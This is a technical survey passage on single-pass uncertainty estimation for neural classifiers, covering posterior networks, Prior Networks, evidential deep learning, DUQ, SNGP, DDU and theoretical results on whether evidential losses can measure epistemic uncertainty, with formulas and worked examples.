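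Training adds two steps to PostNet's procedure. Before joint training, a warm-up fits only the flow to the encoder's features by maximum likelihood. After joint training, a fine-tuning step does the same with the encoder frozen. Fine-tuning matters for interpreting the evidence because the joint loss favors flows that produce useful evidence at training images, even if they don't match the true density of the features. The fine-tuning step fits the flow to the features that the finished encoder produces.

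NatPN also has a guarantee far from the training data, based on the same construction as the overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues. As the input $x$ is scaled up, its latent vector in a ReLU encoder eventually moves along a straight line to infinity. Charpentier and colleagues prove that the density then tends to zero for almost every $x$, if the linear map has independent rows and the density has bounded derivatives.

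The density must approach zero at points farther and farther out because its slope is limited. If it stayed above some fixed level, each of these points would be surrounded by a ball containing at least some minimum probability, and infinitely many separate balls would have a total probability greater than one. The evidence therefore vanishes and the prediction returns to the prior in the same setting where a softmax classifier becomes certain.

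Like Hein's theorem, this one does not strictly apply to images. Whether NatPN detects an unfamiliar image within the normal pixel range depends on where the encoder maps it. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. If its latent space contains no information about colour, a change of colour leaves the density unchanged, and NatPN will probably miss it. They accept that what counts as "unfamiliar" depends on the task.

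### Regression and counts

The separation of evidence from prediction lets NatPN work for any target in the exponential family, a large class of distributions of the form

$$p(y \mid \theta) = h(y)\,\exp\big(\theta \cdot u(y) - A(\theta)\big).$$

The function $u(y)$ summarizes one observation. For a class label it is a list with a 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others, for a count it is the count itself, and for a real number with a normal distribution it is the pair $(y, y^2)$. The parameters are $\theta$, and $A$ and $h$ are fixed functions for each family. Learning about $\theta$ then comes down to averaging summaries. A prior worth $n_0$ observations with average $\chi_0$, combined with $n$ pseudo-observations with average $\chi$, gives

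$$\chi_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_0\chi_0 + n\chi}{n_0 + n}, \qquad n_{\text{post}} = n_0 + n.$$

Setting $n_0 = K$ and $\chi_0 = 1/K$ for every class gives back the classification formula.

One of the paper's tasks is to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme will lend in an hour. For counts, the prior is $\chi_0 = 1$ with $n_0 = 1$. If the decoder predicts 40 rentals and the flow supplies evidence of 9, the updated average is $(1 + 9 \times 40)/10 = 36.1$. The posterior over the true hourly rate is a Gamma distribution with shape 361 and rate 10, whose standard deviation is 1.9. With no evidence, the prediction is the prior average of one rental per hour. For real-valued targets, the decoder predicts the mean and the mean square, and the prior corresponds to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, which is wide for targets rescaled to unit variance.

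The loss has the same form, except that an expected log-likelihood replaces the cross-entropy. For a count $y$ with a Poisson likelihood, and a Gamma distribution of shape $s$ and rate $m$ over the Poisson mean, the expected log-likelihood is $(\psi(s) - \ln m)\,y - s/m - \ln y!$. Charpentier and colleagues tune the entropy weight between zero and $10^{-5}$ for each dataset.

### Combining several posterior networks

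A developer can also train several NatPNs and combine them. Instead of averaging their predictions as a deep ensemble does, the combined model adds up their evidence:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + \sum_m n_m\,\chi_{m,c}.$$

The combined NatPN weights each member's prediction in proportion to its evidence. Suppose, with two classes, one member predicts (0.99, 0.01) with evidence 100 and another predicts (0.01, 0.99) with evidence 0.01. The plain average of the two softmax outputs is (0.5, 0.5), but the combined NatPN gives the first class a probability of 0.98. If neither member has any evidence, the result is the flat prior.

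Under this rule, if both members have evidence of 100 but for different classes, the concentrations are 101 and 101 and the vacuity is 0.01, so the combined model treats the image as familiar but ambiguous. A deep ensemble with the same two predictions would attribute most of its uncertainty to disagreement between members, and so to a lack of knowledge.

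## Other methods that need one forward pass

A posterior network combines a Dirichlet output with a measure of how well the training data covers an image's features. Other single-pass methods use only one of these. Prior Networks and evidential deep learning (EDL) take Dirichlet concentrations straight from the last layer without estimating density. DUQ, SNGP and DDU measure distance or density in feature space but do not output a Dirichlet distribution.

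### Prior Networks

With the exponential output $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, ordinary training leaves the total $\alpha_0$ free. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, keep this output and change the training. Their Prior Network learns to match a sharp target, $\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)$, on familiar images and the flat Dir(1,…,1) on out-of-distribution (OOD) images:

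$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big].$$

Each divergence has a closed form, with $B$ and $\psi$ as in PostNet's loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big] = \ln\frac{B(\alpha)}{B(\hat\alpha)} + \sum_c(\hat\alpha_c-\alpha_c)\big(\psi(\hat\alpha_c)-\psi(\hat\alpha_0)\big).$$

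To build the sharp target, the developer picks a total concentration $\hat\alpha_0$ and gives a share of $1-(K-1)\varepsilon$ to the correct class and $\varepsilon$ to each other class. Without this smoothing, the other concentrations would be zero and the target would be an infinitely narrow spike, which is hard to learn. Malinin and Gales set the total to 1,000 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the CIFAR-10 target is Dir(91,1,…,1), whose vacuity is 0.1. The developer's settings determine the 91, regardless of how many training images lie near the input.

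The second half of the loss requires OOD images during training. For CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100. For MNIST, they generated images with factor analysis, a simple linear model of the digits, and increased its variance so that the samples fell at the edge of the real data. No training set can represent every kind of unfamiliar image, so the method relies on the network also giving flat outputs for kinds of OOD image it wasn't trained on. Training on OOD images also makes some test scores hard to interpret. Malinin and Gales expected a high score on CIFAR-100 because the OOD training images came from that dataset.

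For detecting OOD images, they recommend the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, $H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha))$, which PostNet's loss also rewards. On clean digits, the choice of score made little difference. They then added strong noise to MNIST in both training and testing, which made many digits ambiguous, and used handwritten characters from other alphabets as the OOD images. The AUROC was 0.998 with the Dirichlet entropy, 0.518 with the entropy of the mean prediction, and 0.223 with mutual information (random guessing gives 0.5).

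The direction of the divergence also affects ambiguous images. Suppose half the labels for one kind of CIFAR-10 image are "cat" and half are "dog", so the target alternates between Dir(91,1,1,…,1) and Dir(1,91,1,…,1). The Dirichlet distribution that minimizes the average divergence has a total concentration of only about 3, compared with 10 for the flat distribution, so the ambiguous image would seem even less familiar than an OOD one. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence makes the best match the average of the two targets, Dir(46,46,1,…,1), which is sharp and centred between the two classes. Ulmer reports that Malinin and Gales argued for this reversed form in 2019.

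A Prior Network usually classifies about as well as a single ordinary network, and so worse than an ensemble. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to train the network to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Prediction still takes one pass, but the developer has to train the whole ensemble first.

### Evidential deep learning

EDL needs no OOD images for training. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the softmax with a non-negative function, such as ReLU, and treats its outputs $e_k$ as evidence for each class. The concentrations are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. PostNet uses the same formula, but with a density-based pseudo-count instead of the learned output $e_k$.

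The vocabulary comes from subjective logic, a calculus for opinions that can include "I don't know". An opinion assigns each class a belief mass $b_k$ and leaves the remainder as an uncertainty mass $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u + \sum_k b_k = 1.$$

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that every such opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution. The opinion's vacuity is $u$. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, one of ten classes has evidence of 40 and the others have none, so $\alpha_0 = 50$, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. Dividing the vacuity equally among the classes adds 0.02 to each, which gives that class a predicted probability of 0.82, equal to the Dirichlet mean of 41/50.

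The loss is the expected squared distance between the label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\bar p_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$, it splits into two parts:

$$L = \sum_k (y_k-\bar p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{\alpha_0+1}.$$

The first part is the Brier score of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. In the example, they are 0.036 and 0.006 if the favoured class is correct. With no evidence, they are 0.9 and 0.08.

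Sensoy and colleagues also tried the expected cross-entropy, the main term of PostNet's loss, but found that it produced excessively high belief masses. The squared error also has no finite optimum, but its first part is $90/(10+n)^2$ for ten classes and evidence $n$ for the correct class, so adding evidence soon reduces this part very little.

A second term penalizes evidence for the wrong classes. It resets the concentration of the correct class to 1, keeps the others, and measures how far the resulting distribution, $\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)$, is from flat:

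$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big], \qquad \lambda_t = \min(1,\,t/10),$$

where $t$ is the epoch. The weight grows gradually so that the network does not settle on "I don't know" for difficult images before it has learned to classify them. Suppose the network returns Dir(41,5,1,…,1) and the first class is correct. The squared-error loss is only 0.08, but at full weight the penalty for the four units of misleading evidence is 2.19.

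The penalty applies only to training images, and EDL has no normalized density to limit the evidence it assigns to other images. EDL therefore assigns low evidence to unfamiliar images only if they lack the patterns that produce evidence. Hofman and colleagues cite doubts raised in several recent papers about whether evidential models represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

### Variants of evidential deep learning

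Chen, Gao and Xu's R-EDL (2024) sets $\alpha_k = e_k + \lambda$ and lets the developer tune the prior weight $\lambda$, which EDL fixes at 1. If the evidence is 9 for one of ten classes and 0 for the rest, EDL gives that class a probability of 10/19, or 0.53, while R-EDL with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives it 0.91. R-EDL also drops the variance part of the loss, because shrinking the variance can make overconfidence worse. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) introduced its successor, Re-EDL, which also removes the KL penalty. Yoon and Kim's density-aware EDL (DAEDL, 2024) combines the network's output with the density of the test image's features at prediction time, which makes it similar to a posterior network.

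*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) addresses a training problem in evidential networks that use ReLU. If all of the network's outputs for a labelled image are negative, the evidence is zero for every class. The derivative of ReLU is also zero there, so the image contributes nothing to the next update. The KL penalty cannot help because it never raises the evidence for the correct class, and it may push more images into this state.

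Pandey and colleagues trained a small network on four MNIST digits with the squared-error loss. The evidence fell to zero for two of the digits, and accuracy stayed at 50% after 100 iterations. A softmax network fitted all four. The effect was severe on the larger CIFAR-10 dataset, where, with a different evidential loss, ReLU models reached an average accuracy of 19.5% over three runs, while models with an exponential output reached 95.2%.

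The remedy has two parts. The first is an output function that equals $e^{o}$ for a negative output $o$ and $o+1$ for a positive one, so the evidence is never exactly zero and grows only linearly for large outputs. The second is an extra loss term, $-\nu\,o_y$, which applies when the correct class's output $o_y$ is negative. Here $\nu$ is the vacuity, so the term has the most effect on images without evidence and weakens as evidence accumulates.

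Most of the improvement comes from replacing ReLU with an exponential output, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55.5% to 75.8%. Adding the extra term raised it only to 76.0%. The term matters more when the KL penalty is strong. At a penalty weight of 1, CIFAR-100 accuracy was about 70% with the term and 34.3% without it.

### Feature collapse and DUQ

Distance or density in feature space can be used to detect unfamiliar images only if the encoder keeps them apart from familiar ones. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) use the term feature collapse for when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. No density estimate, however accurate, can then separate them.

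Training for classification encourages feature collapse, because a network loses no accuracy by discarding information that does not help to predict the label. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a problem with two inputs, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, in which the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second input, so its features for the point (1, 1000) look ordinary. Whether a detector should flag this point depends on what the second input means. An extreme value in a medical record probably matters, but an extreme temperature on a distant planet does not.

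Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), represents each class by a centroid $m_c$, a vector of length $n$. A weight matrix $W_c$ for each class transforms the encoder's features, and a kernel converts the distance to the centroid into a number between 0 and 1:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-m_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

The model predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and its uncertainty score is $1-\max_c K_c$. The length scale $\sigma$ determines how quickly the kernel value falls with distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10. At that setting, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives a kernel value of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01.

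Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values need not add up to one, so all of them can be low at once. The loss treats each value as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Gradient descent trains the encoder and the weight matrices, while each centroid is a running average of its class's transformed features.

To counter feature collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty that keeps the output sensitive to the pixels:

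$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty is two-sided, so it rises if the output changes too quickly or too slowly with the input. A one-sided penalty against rapid change did not work in a two-dimensional test, where the model remained certain far from the data.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative. The penalty controls the gradient of a single number, the sum of the kernels, and so only one direction among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. In principle, the features could still collapse in every other direction. Still, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. With pictures of clothing as the familiar data and digits as the OOD data, a weak penalty raised the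 AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and stronger ones lowered it.

DUQ has not scaled well. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), a ResNet-50 version failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalization.

### Spectral normalization

A residual block adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches distances by more than a factor $a$ below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. The triangle inequality gives

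$$(1-a)\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le (1+a)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps tiny input changes from changing the features too much. A map with both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz. A plain layer without the shortcut can map everything to zero, so it has no lower bound.

Spectral normalization constrains the weights of $g$ to limit how much $g$ can increase distances between inputs. After each training step, the method estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm $s$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If $s$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, the method multiplies the matrix by $c/s$. The ReLU that follows cannot increase distances, so it preserves the limit.

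The guarantee is weak for a whole network. WideResNet-28-10 has twelve residual blocks, so with $a = 0.5$ in each, the lower bound shrinks to $0.5^{12}$ and distances could still contract by a factor of 4,096. Other layers, such as batch normalization, also rescale the features. A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features also cannot keep all possible images apart. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) respond that the network only has to preserve meaningful distances between realistic inputs, which remains possible after a large reduction in dimension.

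Experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that architecture matters. They used feature density to detect photographs outside ImageNet's classes and got an AUROC of 0.713 with a spectrally normalized ResNet-50, but only 0.543 with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of residual connections. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a warning by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-pass estimates depends on architecture and training choices.

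### SNGP

Liu and colleagues combined spectral normalization with a Gaussian process in the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points. An exact one would be too expensive for 50,000 images, so SNGP approximates it with $D = 1024$ random features:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-Wh(x)+b), \qquad z_k = \phi(x)^\top\beta_k.$$

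Here $h(x)$ is the encoder's output, and $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that stay fixed. The product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ is close to 1 for two images with similar features and close to 0 for distant ones. Only the output weights $\beta_k$ are trainable in this layer. During the last epoch, SNGP also accumulates a matrix for each class that records which directions the training data covers, and this gives every logit a variance:

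$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad v_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top\Sigma_k\,\phi(x).$$

The sum runs over the training images, and $p_{i,k}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $i$. The variance is about 1 for a new image whose features are far from those of every training image. If 100 training images share the new image's features and each has a predicted probability of 0.5, the variance falls to $1/(1+25) \approx 0.04$. If each probability is 0.99 instead, the variance falls only to about 0.5, so it depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on distance from the training data.

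SNGP predicts by averaging the softmax over several random draws of the logits from these normal distributions, which requires only one pass through the encoder. For OOD detection, Liu and colleagues use the score $K/(K+\sum_k e^{z_k})$, which is the vacuity of an evidential network with evidence $e^{z_k}$.

The goal of distance awareness comes from a worst-case argument. If nothing is known about the labels of out-of-distribution inputs, the safest prediction under the Brier score is a weighted average of the model's prediction and equal class probabilities. The weight on the model's prediction is the probability that the input is in-distribution. NatPN's mean prediction has the same form.

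### DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are necessary. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, one pass through the training set provides the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of each class's features. The density of a new image's features $z$ is then

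$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. Low density marks an unfamiliar image. Where the density is high, the softmax entropy measures ambiguity.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features. Class A has mean (0, 0), class B has mean (4, 0), and both covariance matrices are the identity. Assume the softmax layer has learned the correct boundary, with a logit gap of $4z_1 - 8$ in favour of B, where $z_1$ is the first feature.

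| Features | Density $q(z)$ | $\ln q(z)$ | Probability of B | Softmax entropy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), centre of A | 0.080 | −2.5 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | Familiar and clear |
| (2, 0), halfway between | 0.022 | −3.8 | 0.5 | 0.693 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (12, 0), far beyond B | $10^{-15}$ | −34.5 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | Unfamiliar |

At the halfway point, each Gaussian has a density of $e^{-2}/(2\pi) \approx 0.022$, and so does their average. The far point is 8 units from B, and its density is $0.5\,e^{-32}/(2\pi)$. The softmax gives B a probability close to 1 there, because the point is far on B's side of the boundary. Only the density shows that there are no training data nearby.

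DUQ handles the halfway point less well. With its centroids at the same means and a kernel of $e^{-d^2/2}$ for distance $d$, its uncertainty score would be 0.86 halfway between the classes and 1 at the far point. Mukhoti and colleagues likewise object that an ambiguous image lies far from both centroids and so resembles an unfamiliar one. They also argue that SNGP cannot separate the two uncertainties, because it does not model how the logits of different classes vary together.

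DDU classifies with the softmax layer rather than the Gaussians, because Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a mixture with one component per class may be unable to provide both the best density and the best class probabilities. Unlike a posterior network, DDU therefore leaves an overconfident prediction unchanged, and the user has to check the density separately.

Fitting the Gaussians also requires enough images per class. With 640 features, each covariance matrix has about 205,000 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 provides 5,000 images per class, but CIFAR-100 provides only 500, which is too few to make the matrix invertible unless the developer adds a small constant to its diagonal.

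| Method | What training fits | OOD images needed | Addition to an ordinary network | Sign of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | Sharp Dirichlet targets on familiar images, flat ones on OOD images | Yes | None, apart from an exponential output | High $H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha))$ |
| EDL | Evidence, through squared error and a KL penalty | No | None, apart from a non-negative output | High $K/\alpha_0$ |
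| DUQ | Encoder and class matrices, with a gradient penalty | No | One matrix and one centroid per class | High $1-\max_c K_c$ |
| SNGP | Spectrally normalized encoder and output weights | No | Random features and covariance matrices | High $v_k$ or $K/(K+\sum_k e^{z_k})$ |
| DDU | Spectrally normalized softmax network, then Gaussians | No | One mean and one covariance matrix per class | Low $q(z)$ |

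## Theory: what a single network can learn about its own ignorance

Single-pass methods compute their uncertainty scores, such as vacuity or feature density, from one trained network. Whether a score reflects a lack of knowledge depends on what the training loss rewards, and most training images have only one label each. Since 2022, several theoretical papers have examined whether a network can learn to measure its lack of knowledge from such labels. Networks that output Dirichlet concentrations directly can't, but the question is harder to answer for posterior networks, which add a density that must integrate to one.

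### What single labels leave out

Suppose $Q$ is the right distribution over class probabilities for an image, given everything the training data reveals. A label then arises in two steps: a draw of $p$ from $Q$, and a draw of the class from $p$. If the network outputs a distribution $q$ and the loss is $\ell(q,y)$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\Big[\sum_k p_k\,\ell(q,k)\Big]=\sum_k \mathbb{E}_Q[p_k]\,\ell(q,k).$$

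The right-hand side depends only on the mean of $Q$. Dir(2,2,2) and Dir(200,200,200) have the same mean, so any given output has the same expected loss under both. No choice of $\ell$ can therefore make Dir(2,2,2) the best output in one case and Dir(200,200,200) the best in the other. Two labels per image would carry more information, because if both came from the same $p$, they would agree 43% of the time under Dir(2,2,2) but only 33% of the time under Dir(200,200,200).

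Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made this argument in general form in 2023. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are proper for class probabilities, but Bengs and colleagues showed that essentially no rule is proper for distributions over class probabilities. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, object that the result has limited scope, because many methods instead minimize a divergence from a target distribution. The objection holds for a network that learns to copy an ensemble, since the ensemble supplies several lists of probabilities per image, but not for EDL or PostNet, whose losses compare one predicted Dirichlet distribution with one label.

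An earlier paper by Bengs and colleagues, from 2022, examined PostNet's loss. It required epistemic uncertainty to shrink as the training set grows and to vanish in the limit of infinite data. Estimating a coin's probability of heads shows how the loss fails. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated probability, first for the Bayesian update from a flat prior and then for the distribution that minimizes PostNet's loss with entropy weight $\lambda$.

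| Flips and heads | Bayesian update | Loss with $\lambda = 0$ | Loss with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flip, 1 head | 0.236 | 0 | 0.236 |
| 100 flips, 70 heads | 0.045 | 0 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 flips, 7,000 heads | 0.005 | 0 | 0.248 |

Without the entropy term, the best output is complete certainty after a single flip. With $\lambda = 1$, minimizing the loss gives the right answer for one flip, Dir(2,1), but after 100 flips it gives Dir(1.7,1.3), where Bayes' rule gives Dir(71,31). The loss is averaged over labels and includes an entropy term for each label, so 100 flips have the same total weight as one. Setting $\lambda = 1/100$ would give the Bayesian answer for 100 flips but the wrong answer for any other number of flips.

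The 2022 paper also claimed that a large $\lambda$ violates the second requirement and a small $\lambda$ violates the first. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly treat the entropy of an infinitely narrow distribution as 0 instead of $-\infty$. After correction, the claim about small $\lambda$ no longer holds, while the claim about large $\lambda$ becomes stronger, because the uncertainty does not vanish for any positive $\lambda$.

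### The distribution that the loss aims for

Shen and colleagues derived the optimum exactly. With a flat prior, the entropy of a Dirichlet distribution and its divergence from the prior differ only by sign and a constant. PostNet's loss therefore has the same minimum as the average over labels of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta+\nu e_y)\big],\qquad \nu = 1/\lambda,$$

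where $\beta$ holds the prior concentrations and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the observed class and 0 elsewhere. For each label the target is the prior plus $\nu$ pseudo-observations of that class. Averaging the logarithms of these targets, with the true label probabilities $P(k \mid x)$ as weights, gives $p_k$ an exponent of $\beta_k+\nu P(k \mid x)-1$. That is again a Dirichlet density, so the best output is

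$$\mathrm{Dir}\big(\beta+\nu P(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This formula does not include the number of training images. It applies to PostNet, NatPN when used for classification, the reversed form of Prior Networks on familiar images, and Belief Matching, a variant of EDL that uses the expected cross-entropy. A squared-error version of EDL also has a fixed target that does not depend on the amount of data, but that target has no closed form. The original Prior Network's target is instead a mixture of the per-label targets, and the theorem does not cover methods that copy an ensemble.

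Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, reached the same formula for EDL by a different route and worked out the vacuity. Because the probabilities $P(k \mid x)$ sum to one, the concentrations sum to $\beta_0+\nu$, where $\beta_0$ is the sum of the prior concentrations. The vacuity is therefore

$$\frac{K}{\beta_0+\nu}$$

for every familiar image, however much data there is. With ten classes and a flat prior, $\beta_0 = 10$.

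| True probabilities of the top two classes | $\nu$ | Concentrations | Top predicted probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 10 | 10, 2, 1, …, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 10 | 6, 6, 1, …, 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1,000 | 901, 101, 1, …, 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1,000 | 501, 501, 1, …, 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A developer can lower the vacuity from 0.50 to 0.01 by raising $\nu$ from 10 to 1,000, without adding any training images. This also changes the aleatoric score, which is the mean entropy under the Dirichlet distribution. For the image with two equally likely classes, the score is 1.73 at $\nu = 10$ and 0.75 at $\nu = 1{,}000$, while the true entropy is 0.69.

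Carlotti and colleagues checked the formula on 100,000 points from two well-separated Gaussian clusters. They trained a small network six times, with values of $\nu$ from 1 to 500. The average vacuity on the training points closely matched the prediction, at 0.667 for $\nu = 1$ and 0.004 for $\nu = 500$. They kept the number of points fixed, so the test confirms the effect of $\nu$ but doesn't show that adding data leaves vacuity unchanged. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of more data by training evidential models on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with the sample size, while the average epistemic uncertainty on held-out data stayed almost constant.

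Carlotti's analysis assumes a penalty on all the evidence, but the original EDL of Sensoy and colleagues doesn't penalize evidence for the correct class, so the theorem doesn't describe it exactly. Under the original loss, the evidence for an image whose label is never in doubt therefore depends on when training stops, which makes it no better as a measure of knowledge.

How much this limitation matters depends on the use. Choosing which images to label next requires knowing whether the model has learned a region from 100 images or from 100,000, and a constant vacuity is the same in both cases. Detecting unfamiliar images only requires that they have a higher vacuity than familiar ones. The theorem covers inputs that the data source produces. For other inputs, the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

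Shen and colleagues argue that EDL works in practice as an energy-based detector, a classifier trained to have a large sum of exponentiated logits on familiar images and a small one on OOD images. When they varied $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, smaller values, which push the sum on familiar images higher, always improved OOD detection. They also replaced the Bayesian loss with a squared error between the log concentrations and a fixed target's log concentrations, and the network detected OOD images about as well. This suggests that the Bayesian form of the loss contributes little to OOD detection.

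### One weight for every region

Jürgens and colleagues (2024) compared evidential uncertainty with a reference distribution. To define it, they imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from one source, fitting a model to each, and collecting the predictions for a single input. The spread of these predictions measures how much the prediction depends on which data happened to be in the training set, and it normally narrows as the sets grow.

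According to Shen and colleagues, the results concern two types of loss. The first averages the prediction over the distribution and scores only the result, as is common in evidential regression. It has no unique optimum, because distributions of different widths can give the same average. The second averages the loss itself over the distribution, as PostNet and NatPN do. Without a regularizer, the optimal distribution is concentrated on a single point. With a regularizer, there is always some regularization weight for which the optimum differs from the reference distribution.

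That last statement leaves open whether another weight would be right. The exact formula shows that a single weight can be right for two regions only if they contain equal amounts of data. For example, $\nu = 100$ might give about the right spread in a region with 100 similar training images, but in a region with 10,000, it supplies only a hundredth of the evidence that counting the images would.

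| Result | Losses it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bengs and colleagues (2022) | Expected cross-entropy with an entropy term (PostNet) | Uncertainty doesn't behave properly as data grows; one of three claims fails after correction |
| Bengs and colleagues (2023) | Any loss that compares a predicted distribution with one label | No such loss rewards the true spread |
| Jürgens and colleagues (2024) | Two types of evidential loss, for classes, real numbers and counts | Optimum not unique, a single point, or different from the reference for some weight |
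| Shen and colleagues | Reversed Prior Networks, Belief Matching, PostNet, NatPN; EDL without a closed form | Optimum is a fixed target set by $\nu$ |
| Carlotti and colleagues | EDL with expected cross-entropy and a penalty on all evidence | Vacuity is $K/(\beta_0+\nu)$ |

### Pseudo-counts from a separate density

Carlotti and colleagues' remedy, DIP-EDL (density-informed pseudo-count EDL), lets the evidence vary with the data. In a small region around $x$, the expected number of training images is proportional to $n\,P(x)$, where $n$ is the size of the training set and $P(x)$ is the density of the data. The method estimates this density and the class probabilities separately and multiplies them:

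$$\alpha_k(x) = \beta_k + n\,\hat P(x)\,\hat P(k \mid x).$$

With ten classes, a flat prior and a density of 0.01, a training set of 1,000 images gives evidence of 10 and a vacuity of 0.5. With 100,000 images, the evidence is 1,000 and the vacuity is 0.01. These match the table's values for $\nu = 10$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, but here the amount of data determines them.

NatPN uses the same formula with a chosen budget instead of $n$. It mainly fits its encoder, classifier and density together, while DIP-EDL fits the classifier and the density estimator separately and can use any existing model for either. For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the 640 features of a spectrally normalized WideResNet-28-10, which is close to DDU with a Dirichlet output. For MNIST, they fitted a normalizing flow to the pixels.

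They prove that if both estimates converge to the truth as $n$ grows, the Dirichlet distribution closes in on the true class probabilities. The mean tends to $P(k \mid x)$, and the variance is approximately

$$\frac{P(k \mid x)\big(1-P(k \mid x)\big)}{\beta_0+n\,P(x)+1},$$

which tends to zero wherever the density is positive. EDL lacks this property.

The theorem does not rule out high evidence where the true density is zero, because the estimate can converge to zero there while the evidence, which is $n$ times the estimate, keeps growing. For example, if the estimated density at an unfamiliar image is $1/\sqrt{n}$, then with 10,000 training images the estimate is 0.01 and the evidence is 100. With a million, the estimate falls to 0.001 but the evidence rises to 1,000. The prediction returns to the prior only if the estimate shrinks faster than $1/n$.

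The formula also depends implicitly on the choice of units. The expected number of images in a region is $n\,P(x)$ times the region's volume, and DIP-EDL in effect sets that volume to one. For MNIST, rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every density by $255^{784}$, about $10^{1887}$, without changing the images.

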